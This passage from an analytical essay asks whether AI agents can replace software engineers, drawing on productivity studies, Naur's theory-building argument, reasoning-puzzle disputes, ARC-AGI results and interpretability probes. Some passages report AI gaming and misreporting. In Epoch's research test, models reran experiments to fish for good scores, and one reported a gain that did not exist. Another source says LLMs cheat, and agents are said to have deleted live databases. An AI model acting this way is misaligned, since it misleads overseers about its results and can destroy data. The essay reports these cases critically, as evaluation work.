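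In surveys, programmers report spending far less than nine-tenths of their time writing code. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 developers at the software company SAP spent 29% of their week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers and found that coding took only about 11% of their time. At that share, cutting coding time to zero would speed up their work by a factor of only 1.12. However, just 8% of the developers invited gave complete answers, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive at the time. *Today was a Good Day*, an older study of Microsoft developers by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, drew on almost 6,000 responses and cited earlier estimates ranging from 9% to 61%.

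These figures vary partly because surveys define coding differently. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares the 11% with another survey's figure of more than 60%, which counts debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) as coding.

The definition matters because p is the share of the work that a tool can speed up, and agents do more than write code. If they could also take over the debugging and test runs at SAP, p would be 0.53 and the limit would be about 2.1 instead of 1.4. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists routine test generation, straightforward bug fixes and small integration jobs among the tasks that look more exposed than they did a few years ago. Agents can also draft requirements, read whole codebases and review code. The limit rises from 2 at p = 0.5 to 5 at p = 0.8 and 10 at p = 0.9.

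The rest of the work may also take less time than before. Many meetings exist because several people are working on the same program, so a smaller team would need fewer. But a team that produces more code also has more to review.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. With all three, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people install.

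Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it. An elasticity of zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and the higher the elasticity, the more easily either can replace the other. In the simplest such model, where both start with equal weight, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 2^(1/3) − 1, or about 26%.

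These results support Brooks's reasoning, but the factor of 1.3 is not a permanent limit. A release can contain any amount of work, so developers who put more into each one would show little increase in releases. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for internal use. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people do because AI is bad at them. The brilliant contractor could do those tasks easily, and a better model might too.

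Even a fixed limit would not protect every job. With a speed-up of 1.43, a company could produce the same software with 30% fewer hours of work. Whether it would cut staff or build more software depends on demand.

### The program in its makers' heads

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the minds of the programmers, rather than code. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used it for the knowledge that lets people do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to add something new.

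Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a somewhat larger language on a different computer, and group A gave it the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Group B was highly motivated, yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design, even though the compiler already had facilities for the purpose. Each time, group A saw the problem at once and suggested a simple solution. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without any help from group A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

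Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if people keep running it. He thought nobody could recover the theory from documents alone, and that new programmers have to learn it by working closely with people who already have it.

Group B is about as close to the brilliant contractor as a real case is likely to come, so Naur's argument does not depend on any special weakness of machines. But his example is weaker than he thought, because the knowledge that group B failed to apply was in the documentation, which discussed the overlooked facilities at length. An agent that could read all the documents and keep them in view might have done better.

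Naur also gave a general reason for thinking that text cannot convey the theory. To fit a new demand into a program, a programmer must see how it resembles what the program already does. Naur held that nobody can reduce this kind of similarity to rules, any more than they can the recognition of faces or tunes. In 1985 that was a strong argument against machines that followed explicit rules. Software has since learned to recognise faces and tunes from examples, so the lack of rules no longer shows that a machine can't recognise this kind of similarity.

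Naur's argument is stronger for knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as the reason for an odd rule in a billing system. The contractor would also lack that knowledge and have to ask, as would many of the company's own engineers, because the people who knew have left or forgotten. A company may well depend on programs that are dead by Naur's definition, and an agent that has read all the code may then be a better source of information about them than the staff. Naur advised throwing a dead program away and writing a new one, which takes far less work with agents.

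In Zed's *Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software* (August 2025), Conrad Irwin, who works on the code editor Zed, makes a similar argument about LLMs in particular. He says that good engineers work in a loop. They form a mental model of the requirements, write the code, form a second model of what the code does, and then change the code or the requirements where the two differ. Irwin grants that LLMs can write code, run tests and read the results, but says that they cannot keep the two models clear enough to compare them. In his account, they assume that their code works. When a test fails, they have to guess whether the code or the test is wrong, and sometimes they delete everything and start again. He attributes this to LLMs overlooking missing information, giving too much weight to whatever came last, and inventing details.

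People often try to fix such problems by giving the LLM more information. In *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It'll Fix Everything*, Nielsen contrasts this with how a person revises and simplifies a mental model until the solution appears.

The contractor would have none of these faults, so Irwin's argument depends on how accurately he describes the models. He knew the models could change, and wrote that engineers were in the driver's seat "at least for now". A year later, an AI used the output of 24 debugging patches to narrow down Torvalds's graphics fault. Zed's *On Programming with Agents* reports that more of Irwin's colleagues have since started working with agents every day. This does not prove that an agent can keep a clear model of a very large program, but the 2025 essay is not evidence of a lasting limit.

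### What a request leaves out

Suppose the owner of a small clinic asks for a login page where patients can see their test results. Any programmer could start work on that request, but it leaves out how many wrong passwords should lock an account, whether a parent can log in for a child, and how soon the page should log out a patient who is using a library computer. It also leaves out which error message should appear when a login fails. "No account uses this address" helps a patient who has mistyped an email address, but it also lets a nosy employer enter an employee's address and find out whether that person is a patient.

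If the owner does not make the choices a request leaves open, whoever or whatever writes the code will make them, perhaps without noticing. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices allow 2²⁰, or more than a million, different programs that all match the request.

A brilliant contractor would have to ask the owner too. Brooks thought asking was not enough, because clients cannot specify a modern software product completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it. Automatic checks cannot fill the gaps in a specification either, since, as Brooks pointed out, even a perfect proof of correctness shows only that the program meets its specification. If nobody thought about the error message, the clinic's page will pass its tests with either wording.

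There are good replies to this. An agent can settle many of the choices by following common practice, such as showing a login error that does not reveal who has an account. It can ask the owner about parents and children, and it can build three versions in an afternoon for the owner to try. Brooks himself recommended quick prototypes as one of the few ways to reduce the essential difficulty, so producing code quickly helps with the part of the job that he thought tools could do little about.

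Someone who knows the clinic and has the authority to decide must still answer the questions, but that person could be the owner. An engineer contributes by knowing which questions to ask, and an agent may learn that too. Until it does so reliably, the owner risks accepting a default without realising there was a choice, and finding out only when a patient complains.

*The End of Software Engineering* gives the most radical answer, which is to do without the program. The clinic's agent might simply send the patients their results. But it would still have to determine whether a parent may see them, and its decision might change from one day to the next. When developers write a program, they make each choice once, and the program then repeats it with little computation. Doing without a program makes more sense for a one-off job, such as tidying up a spreadsheet.

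### Deciding and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) combine several of these ideas in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, an essay published in June on their site AI as Normal Technology. They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding includes framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning. Executing means designing and writing the program. Delivering covers testing, integration, maintenance and being accountable for the result. All three require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings, and engineers move back and forth between them. They think AI has already removed most of the human effort from execution, so even instant and perfect execution would change little. They argue that deciding and delivering resist automation for reasons that better models alone will not overcome.

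As evidence, they cite the GitHub study for an eightfold increase in lines of code and 30% more releases, but these figures come from two different results. With agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code increased eightfold and releases rose by 20%. With all the tools together, lines of code increased 17-fold and releases rose by 30%. Either correct pair supports their point equally well.

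Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more and more of the decisions in software work. But they argue that once every company can leave a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people will move on to harder decisions. They see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

That conclusion doesn't follow. There may always be harder decisions, but people will make them only if they stay better at it than the models, so this part of the argument depends on the models' limits after all. After a few months at the company, the brilliant contractor could make most of those decisions, leaving the company to choose its aims.

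They give two reasons why people will keep the delivery layer. One is that today's AI is too unreliable for a team to ship critical code without fully testing and understanding it, though better models could remove this problem. The other is that society can decide, through shared norms, law and policy, to keep people accountable even if the technical barriers disappear.

Critics reply that companies will not pay for so much supervision. The paper describes the cases of agents deleting live databases as rare blunders that became well known because they are shocking. It also acknowledges that nobody has good data on how often people let agents do risky work without proper supervision.

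They expect the engineer to become something like a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. A crane needs an operator, but a building site with a crane needs fewer people to carry things. The comparison suggests that some engineers will still be needed, but it doesn't suggest that as many will be. For how many engineers will be needed, they rely on other evidence, including layoffs that companies blamed on AI. A reader of the essay commented that junior engineers learn the trade by executing, so if agents do that work, there may be too few experienced people in five years to do the deciding and delivering.

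### Owning software without understanding it

According to Ewerlöf, most of the cost of running software at scale comes after the code is written, from maintenance, reliability, security and similar needs. When a program fails, its owners must be able to work out why and repair it. Ewerlöf argues that nobody can be responsible for something they do not understand. An AI cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so people remain accountable for the code it writes and must understand that code themselves.

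Ewerlöf names four exceptions where people do not strictly need to read the code: personal software, proofs of concept, throwaway automation whose results are easy to check, and weapons, whose makers want to cause harm. In other cases, the effort put into understanding the code should grow with the damage a mistake could do. That damage depends on how many people use the program, whether a failure can spread, how well the surrounding system contains it, and how soon someone would notice. A script that sorts holiday photos needs much less attention than software for a hospital or a power plant.

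Ewerlöf also claims that coding will be one of the last areas that current LLMs take over, because computers do not tolerate errors in logic the way readers tolerate a clumsy sentence. This argument is about the models, and it is doubtful because the same strictness gives an agent exact feedback. Ewerlöf credits the models' success with code to this feedback, but warns that the process hides some errors and that LLMs cheat.

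The argument about ownership is better, but most owners have never had the understanding of their code that it requires. The head of a bank is accountable for millions of lines of code that she has never read. She relies on tests, audits, and engineers who may have inherited the code from people who have left. She needs good grounds for confidence, which can come from someone who has read the code, but also from a trial with a few users, an early alarm, and a quick way to restore the old version. If agents came to catch more faults in review than people do, a careful owner would rely on their reviews. The need for human understanding therefore shrinks as the tools improve, although someone has to be able to step in when the tools fail.

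Accountability does not shrink in this way. A contractor can sign a contract, take out insurance and be sued, so a bank can hand over some of the liability along with the work. An agent can do none of this, but the company that sells it could, if it were willing to guarantee the agent's work. Better models would make such a guarantee cheaper to offer.

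## Experiments on unfamiliar problems

A company that guaranteed an agent's work would need to know how well the agent handles problems unlike any in its training data. Knowing this would also help test the pattern-based account. If an LLM only recombines what it has read, it should do worse when someone rewords a familiar problem but keeps its structure, and it should make no progress on a problem that nobody has solved.

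Researchers have tried both, but the results are easy to misread because a model can get the right answer by a trick or fail because of something that has little to do with its reasoning.

### How to test an alien mind

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks AI researchers should learn from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists can't assume their subjects think like human adults. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and offers six principles for testing it. She had presented them in a 2025 conference talk, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

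One of her examples is Clever Hans, a German horse that in 1904 seemed able to do arithmetic and tell the time, answering by tapping a hoof. An official study found his abilities genuine, and he could perform even when his trainer was away. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer, or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

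Mitchell asks researchers to watch for their own habit of seeing human qualities in machines, and to run control experiments that could expose a trick like the horse's. She also asks them to vary the questions, investigate how the system gets its answers, study its failures, and publish negative results. She wants them to distinguish competence from performance, since a system may have an ability and still fail a test of it because the test also requires something unrelated. For example, babies under about nine months don't look for a hidden toy, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later psychologists thought that the babies do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements.

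Mitchell and Martha Lewis varied the questions in a test of analogies, such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" In an earlier paper, GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on most puzzles of this sort. Lewis and Mitchell supplied a made-up alphabet, with some letters in a different order or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models did much worse.

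In 2024 a group at Apple found a similar weakness in school arithmetic. Their test, GSM-Symbolic, changed the names and numbers in word problems from a popular benchmark. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when the problem included an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. These were good experiments, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

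Two experiments from 2023 also tested models on altered Python. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) used programs that began by swapping the names of two built-in functions, such as those for measuring length and printing. The models kept using the old meanings, and some larger ones were more confident in the mistake. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues) tested GPT-4 on a version of Python that counts positions in a list from one instead of zero. GPT-4 could often follow the new rule, but it did clearly worse than in ordinary Python.

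In both experiments, the model had to answer without running any code. A coding agent that assumed the wrong rule would usually get an error or a strange result as soon as it ran the program. A fair test of today's agents would let them experiment in the altered language and would measure how many attempts they needed.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started the best-known dispute over unfamiliar problems by reporting that models trained to reason at length break down on puzzles beyond a certain size. The Apple researchers chose puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time, and used a simulator to check every move.

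In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes are stacked in order of size on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. This takes T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 moves, and since one disk takes one move, T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767.

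Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon fell to nearly zero as disks were added. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

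Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, that the models had lacked the space to write out their answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within Apple's limit of 64,000. A list for 13 disks takes about 82,000 and doesn't fit. The models sometimes stopped partway and wrote that they were doing so to avoid making the answer too long.

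The token limit can't explain failure at eight disks, where the 255 moves need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. But stopping early would leave a correct but incomplete list, whereas Apple's simulator found wrong moves, typically around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found failures at seven or eight disks, although the limit never cut an answer short.

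Occasional mistakes could account for some of the failures. A model that used the correct method but got one move in a thousand wrong would solve eight disks 77% of the time (0.999²⁵⁵), ten disks 36% of the time, and 15 disks practically never. A first mistake around move 40 suggests a much higher error rate. The Apple team also switched off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and the model still failed at eight disks.

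Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reported results that partly supported both sides of the argument. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave it the current position each time, so the length of the full solution no longer mattered. The model still had trouble at around eight disks.

A retest of River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, favored the models. In the puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to get six or more pairs across with a boat that holds three, which is impossible, as Lawsen also pointed out. On versions that have a solution, Gemini brought 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four. It struggled with four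 or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple dropped the impossible cases and replied that the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The same models could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. The team suspected that the web has fewer worked examples of River Crossing. If so, the models did better on the more familiar puzzle even though it was longer, as the pattern-based account predicts. The limit was not permanent, though, since Gemini had little trouble with the two-person boat that Apple had used for three pairs.

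When Lawsen instead asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. The Apple team objected that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compared the request to a student complaining that software could do the integrals in a maths exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands.

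The objection is fair as a point about intelligence, but employers don't require programmers to work without tools. A programmer who needed 32,767 correct moves would also write a program to generate them. A model can therefore fail Apple's test of reasoning and still do the job.

Engineers can also design systems that compensate for a model's errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system split the task into tiny steps and had several runs of a model vote on each one. Because people designed the split, the result is evidence that the system can carry out a method reliably, but not that it can invent one.

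### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

A puzzle with a well-known method can't show how well a system learns something new. François Chollet, an AI researcher, made learning the centre of his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). For Chollet, intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the technical detail, the measure is

intelligence ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

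averaged over many tasks. Joscha Bach's complaint that LLMs have to consume the entire internet is about the bottom of this fraction.

Chollet built a test, ARC-AGI, on the same idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle. The puzzles assume only basic ideas about objects, small numbers and shapes. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind of puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. Its score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so a system that finds the solution after thousands of random moves gets a low score.

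The November scores in this table are from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The 2025 contest result and the human results for the grid puzzles are from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report.

| Test | People | An earlier AI result | GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | o3: 87.5%, at nearly $5,000 per task | 98.5% | 98.5% |
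| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two testers solved every task | Best contest entry of 2025: 24%, at $0.20 per task | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Their action counts set the baseline | Claude Opus 5, July 2026: 30.2% | 100% | 97.7% |

Cost matters because ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* treats efficiency as part of intelligence. By that standard, o3's result was much less impressive than its score. Cheap systems have since caught up on the second test, ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85% with programs that can run offline, and the best reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

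AI systems beat the third test, ARC-AGI-3, within a few months. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) listed that model's 30.2% as the highest score as of 24 July. Scores have risen since then, partly because of better models and partly because of better harnesses, the programs that run a model in a loop. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved a longstanding conjecture in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. Its score tripled once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed old material to make room. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new one.

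GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system (EconoTimes, 2026). The standard run cost about $26,000. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with a more elaborate agent system, but tested it on the public games, which developers can study in advance.

Mitchell's distinction between competence and performance helps interpret the gap. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly at a new game, but nobody would attribute that to low intelligence. The higher scores are therefore a better guide to what the models can do, as long as the harness contains no hints about the games. They are also more relevant to software engineering, because people use coding agents with a harness.

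It is harder to say whether the models are intelligent by Chollet's definition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as people do. The testers had expected it to need many more. Within a game, then, Astra learns about as efficiently as a person. But Chollet's definition also counts training as experience, and we can't tell from a score how many similar games a model practised on beforehand.

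Some smaller models may have done well on grid puzzles because they were trained on many similar ones. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. A general ability to learn should have carried over better, although a poor harness could also have held the models back in the games.

A correct grid may also come from the wrong rule. Mitchell and her colleagues gave o3 and two other reasoning models a simpler set of ARC puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Some of the models' rules relied on the numbers that encode the colours, which are irrelevant to the puzzle, so these rules may fail if the encoding changes.

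In March 2026 Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she did not think LLMs yet had the world models and the grasp of analogy that people use to deal with novelty. The ARC-AGI-3 scores since then count against her view, because the games were designed to require those abilities. But by her own principles, someone should alter the games and find out how the models win them.

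### Results that nobody had found before

When a model solves an open problem, it cannot have taken the answer from a look-up table or its training set, because nobody had written the answer down. In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. In the note, which Willison reproduced, Knuth says he will have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

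In July a Claude model found a new attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, describes it as a real but limited result. The attack still takes exponential time, but it roughly halves the bits of security, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to recover would take about 2⁶⁴. HAWK was not yet in use.

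Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an employee asked an unreleased model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the function's zeros that satisfy it. A proof made with AI followed in November. Anthropic says the model was sceptical at first and reached its result "after some encouraging prompts". Linus Torvalds had to persist in the same way when his AI kept calling a graphics fault unsolvable.

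The October result on 3-SAT apparently needed no such help. Solving a 3-SAT problem means determining whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but in the worst case each extra variable still multiplied the running time by some fixed factor, and many computer scientists assumed that it always would. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic presented a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, and said that an internal model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

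OpenAI's most famous result came in September, when its agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, an important idea came from people, but the agents still had to complete the proof.

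If the pattern-based account allows that models can combine known techniques in new ways, it can explain these results, but it no longer predicts that LLMs will fail on new problems. The results are much weaker evidence of reliability, because companies announce their successes, and nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many problems the models attempted.

### New work without a clear check

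These mathematical problems had also all been stated exactly beforehand, and an expert or a proof checker could tell whether a solution was right. Agents have also made progress on engineering problems with a definite score. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, in which Claude Fable introduced new ideas, while older models had mostly adjusted settings. Prime Intellect ran a similar experiment without internet access and got improvements, but every winning technique resembled something already published.

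*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no gain, although the model reported one.

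This task also had a score, but each trial used a lot of resources and the results varied by chance. Both models exploited this variation by rerunning almost identical experiments until one scored well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up barely mentioned them. Newer models that apparently remembered the human method also fell short of its results, so coming up with the method was not the only difficulty.

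The comparison is somewhat biased against the models because Epoch chose a human method that had worked. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have found nothing as good. For a fair comparison, Epoch would need to give human researchers the same task and count their failures too.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions with no score to optimize. They gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of one unpublished paper each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and further money for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6. One got a 2 and the other a 1.

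The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, which surprised most of the researchers the team had asked for predictions. But their research judgement was poor. They began with sensible ideas, similar to those the team had started from, and abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults.

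Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the questions. However, the grades were not close to the borderline, and the faults were the same in every run. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, whereas Epoch's models, which had been given a number to raise, inflated theirs.

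In 2026, models could solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades and still not notice that an experiment was too small to prove anything. Their ability is so uneven that it is hard to call them simply intelligent or unintelligent. New work is easier for them when they get reliable feedback on whether they have succeeded.

Programming includes both kinds of new work. Making a database query ten times as fast without changing its answers has a clear check, even if nobody has done it before. Choosing how to divide a large program into parts has no such check, because a bad choice may cause no trouble until someone tries to change the program two years later.

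But agents may eventually learn judgement. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get reviews from other AI systems, and the final reviews raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could train agents to produce it by using the reviewers' verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. The experiment couldn't show whether AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

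## Studies of what happens inside the models

When a model solves a new problem, we know that it did not look up the answer, but not how it found it. The pattern-based account is a claim about this mechanism. A model that tracks what a program does could give the same answers as one that relies on familiar names and phrases, so behaviour alone cannot show which mechanism a model uses. Philosophers disagree about whether mechanism matters for intelligence, but knowing it helps predict mistakes, because shortcuts tend to fail when circumstances change. Researchers can look for shortcuts directly, since they can record and change any number an LLM computes.

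### How a probe works

For each token it reads, an LLM computes a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network adds its results to these numbers and passes the list on. The numbers are not labelled, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

Suppose they want to know whether a model that is reading a program keeps track of whether the variable "total" is positive. They give the model thousands of programs, save its list of numbers at a chosen point in each, and run the programs to get the true answers. They then train a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict the answer from the list. The simplest kind computes

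P(total is positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list, w gives each number in it a weight, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b. Finally, the researchers try the probe on programs it was not trained on. If it does much better than guessing, the information is somewhere in the list.

Two doubts remain. The list may hold only a copy of the program's text, from which the probe has learned to work out the answer. Or the list may contain the answer without the model using it. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that, for code, a probe may recover an answer that the model's remaining layers cannot.

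To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers alter the list until the probe reads "negative", let the model continue, and check whether it now writes as if the total were negative. They also make random changes of the same size for comparison, because any large disturbance will affect the output.

In the best-known success of this kind, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on transcripts of the board game Othello, which list the moves but never show the board. Using probes, the researchers could still read the position of the pieces from the model's activity. When they edited the model's internal representation of that position, the model chose moves that fit the edited board.

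### A robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) looked for something similar in a model of code. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version had no loops or conditions, and its five commands were for moving, turning left or right, and putting down or picking up a marker. They trained a model on 500,000 random programs. Each program followed five pairs of grids that showed the world before and after it ran, but the training text never showed what happened in between.

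By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new pairs of grids. Jin and Rinard used probes to read where the robot would be after each command, which way it would face, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. On average across these three facts, the simplest probe was right 63% of the time and the most powerful 82%. The probes' accuracy rose as the model got better at writing correct programs.

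Their control experiment tested whether the model or the probe was working out the robot's position. They kept the model's recorded activity but changed what the commands meant, so that "turn right", for example, now moved the robot forward. They then worked out where the robot would have gone under the new rules and trained new probes to predict that. If the model had stored only a list of commands, the new probes should have learned the false meanings as easily as the original probes learned the true ones. The new probes were less accurate, at 53% compared with 63% for the simplest probe and 76% compared with 82% for the most powerful.

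This rules out the idea that the model held only text and the probes supplied all the meaning. The small drop for the most powerful probe suggests that it could work out much of the meaning itself, so the simple probe is better evidence. Jin and Rinard did not edit the model's activity, so their experiment doesn't establish that the model used what it had stored. They also reported signs that the model represented steps it had not yet written, but this evidence is thin. Two steps ahead, the best probe was right 77% of the time, while a guess that nothing would change was right 76% of the time.

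The result still weakens Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They had granted that a learner could get some meaning from code paired with its results if its developers equipped it to interpret them. This model's developers did not equip it this way. They trained it only to predict the next token.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A probe can detect only what researchers think to test for. In 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a way to follow a calculation through a model without deciding in advance what to look for. The researchers build a "replacement model" by swapping parts of the original network for a component that imitates them and is easier to interpret. This component splits the network's activity into features that each respond to a recognisable kind of input, and the researchers trace how the features affect one another.

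They used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model combines two calculations rather than working from right to left as children learn to do. One group of features estimates the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives roughly 92. Another group deals only with the last digits and has in effect memorised that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

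When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the textbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They had found a different method inside the model. Their explanation is that the model learned to add by one process and learned to explain addition by another, from explanations that people had written.

Both sides can use this result. The model relies on a memorised table and a rough estimate, which resembles the pattern-based account. But the table has only 100 entries, and there are 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, so the model calculates most of its answers. It also uses the table when nobody has asked for a sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 plus 9 helped it predict the year, because 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the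 prediction changed to 1998. They made this change in the original model, which matters because the replacement model only approximates it.

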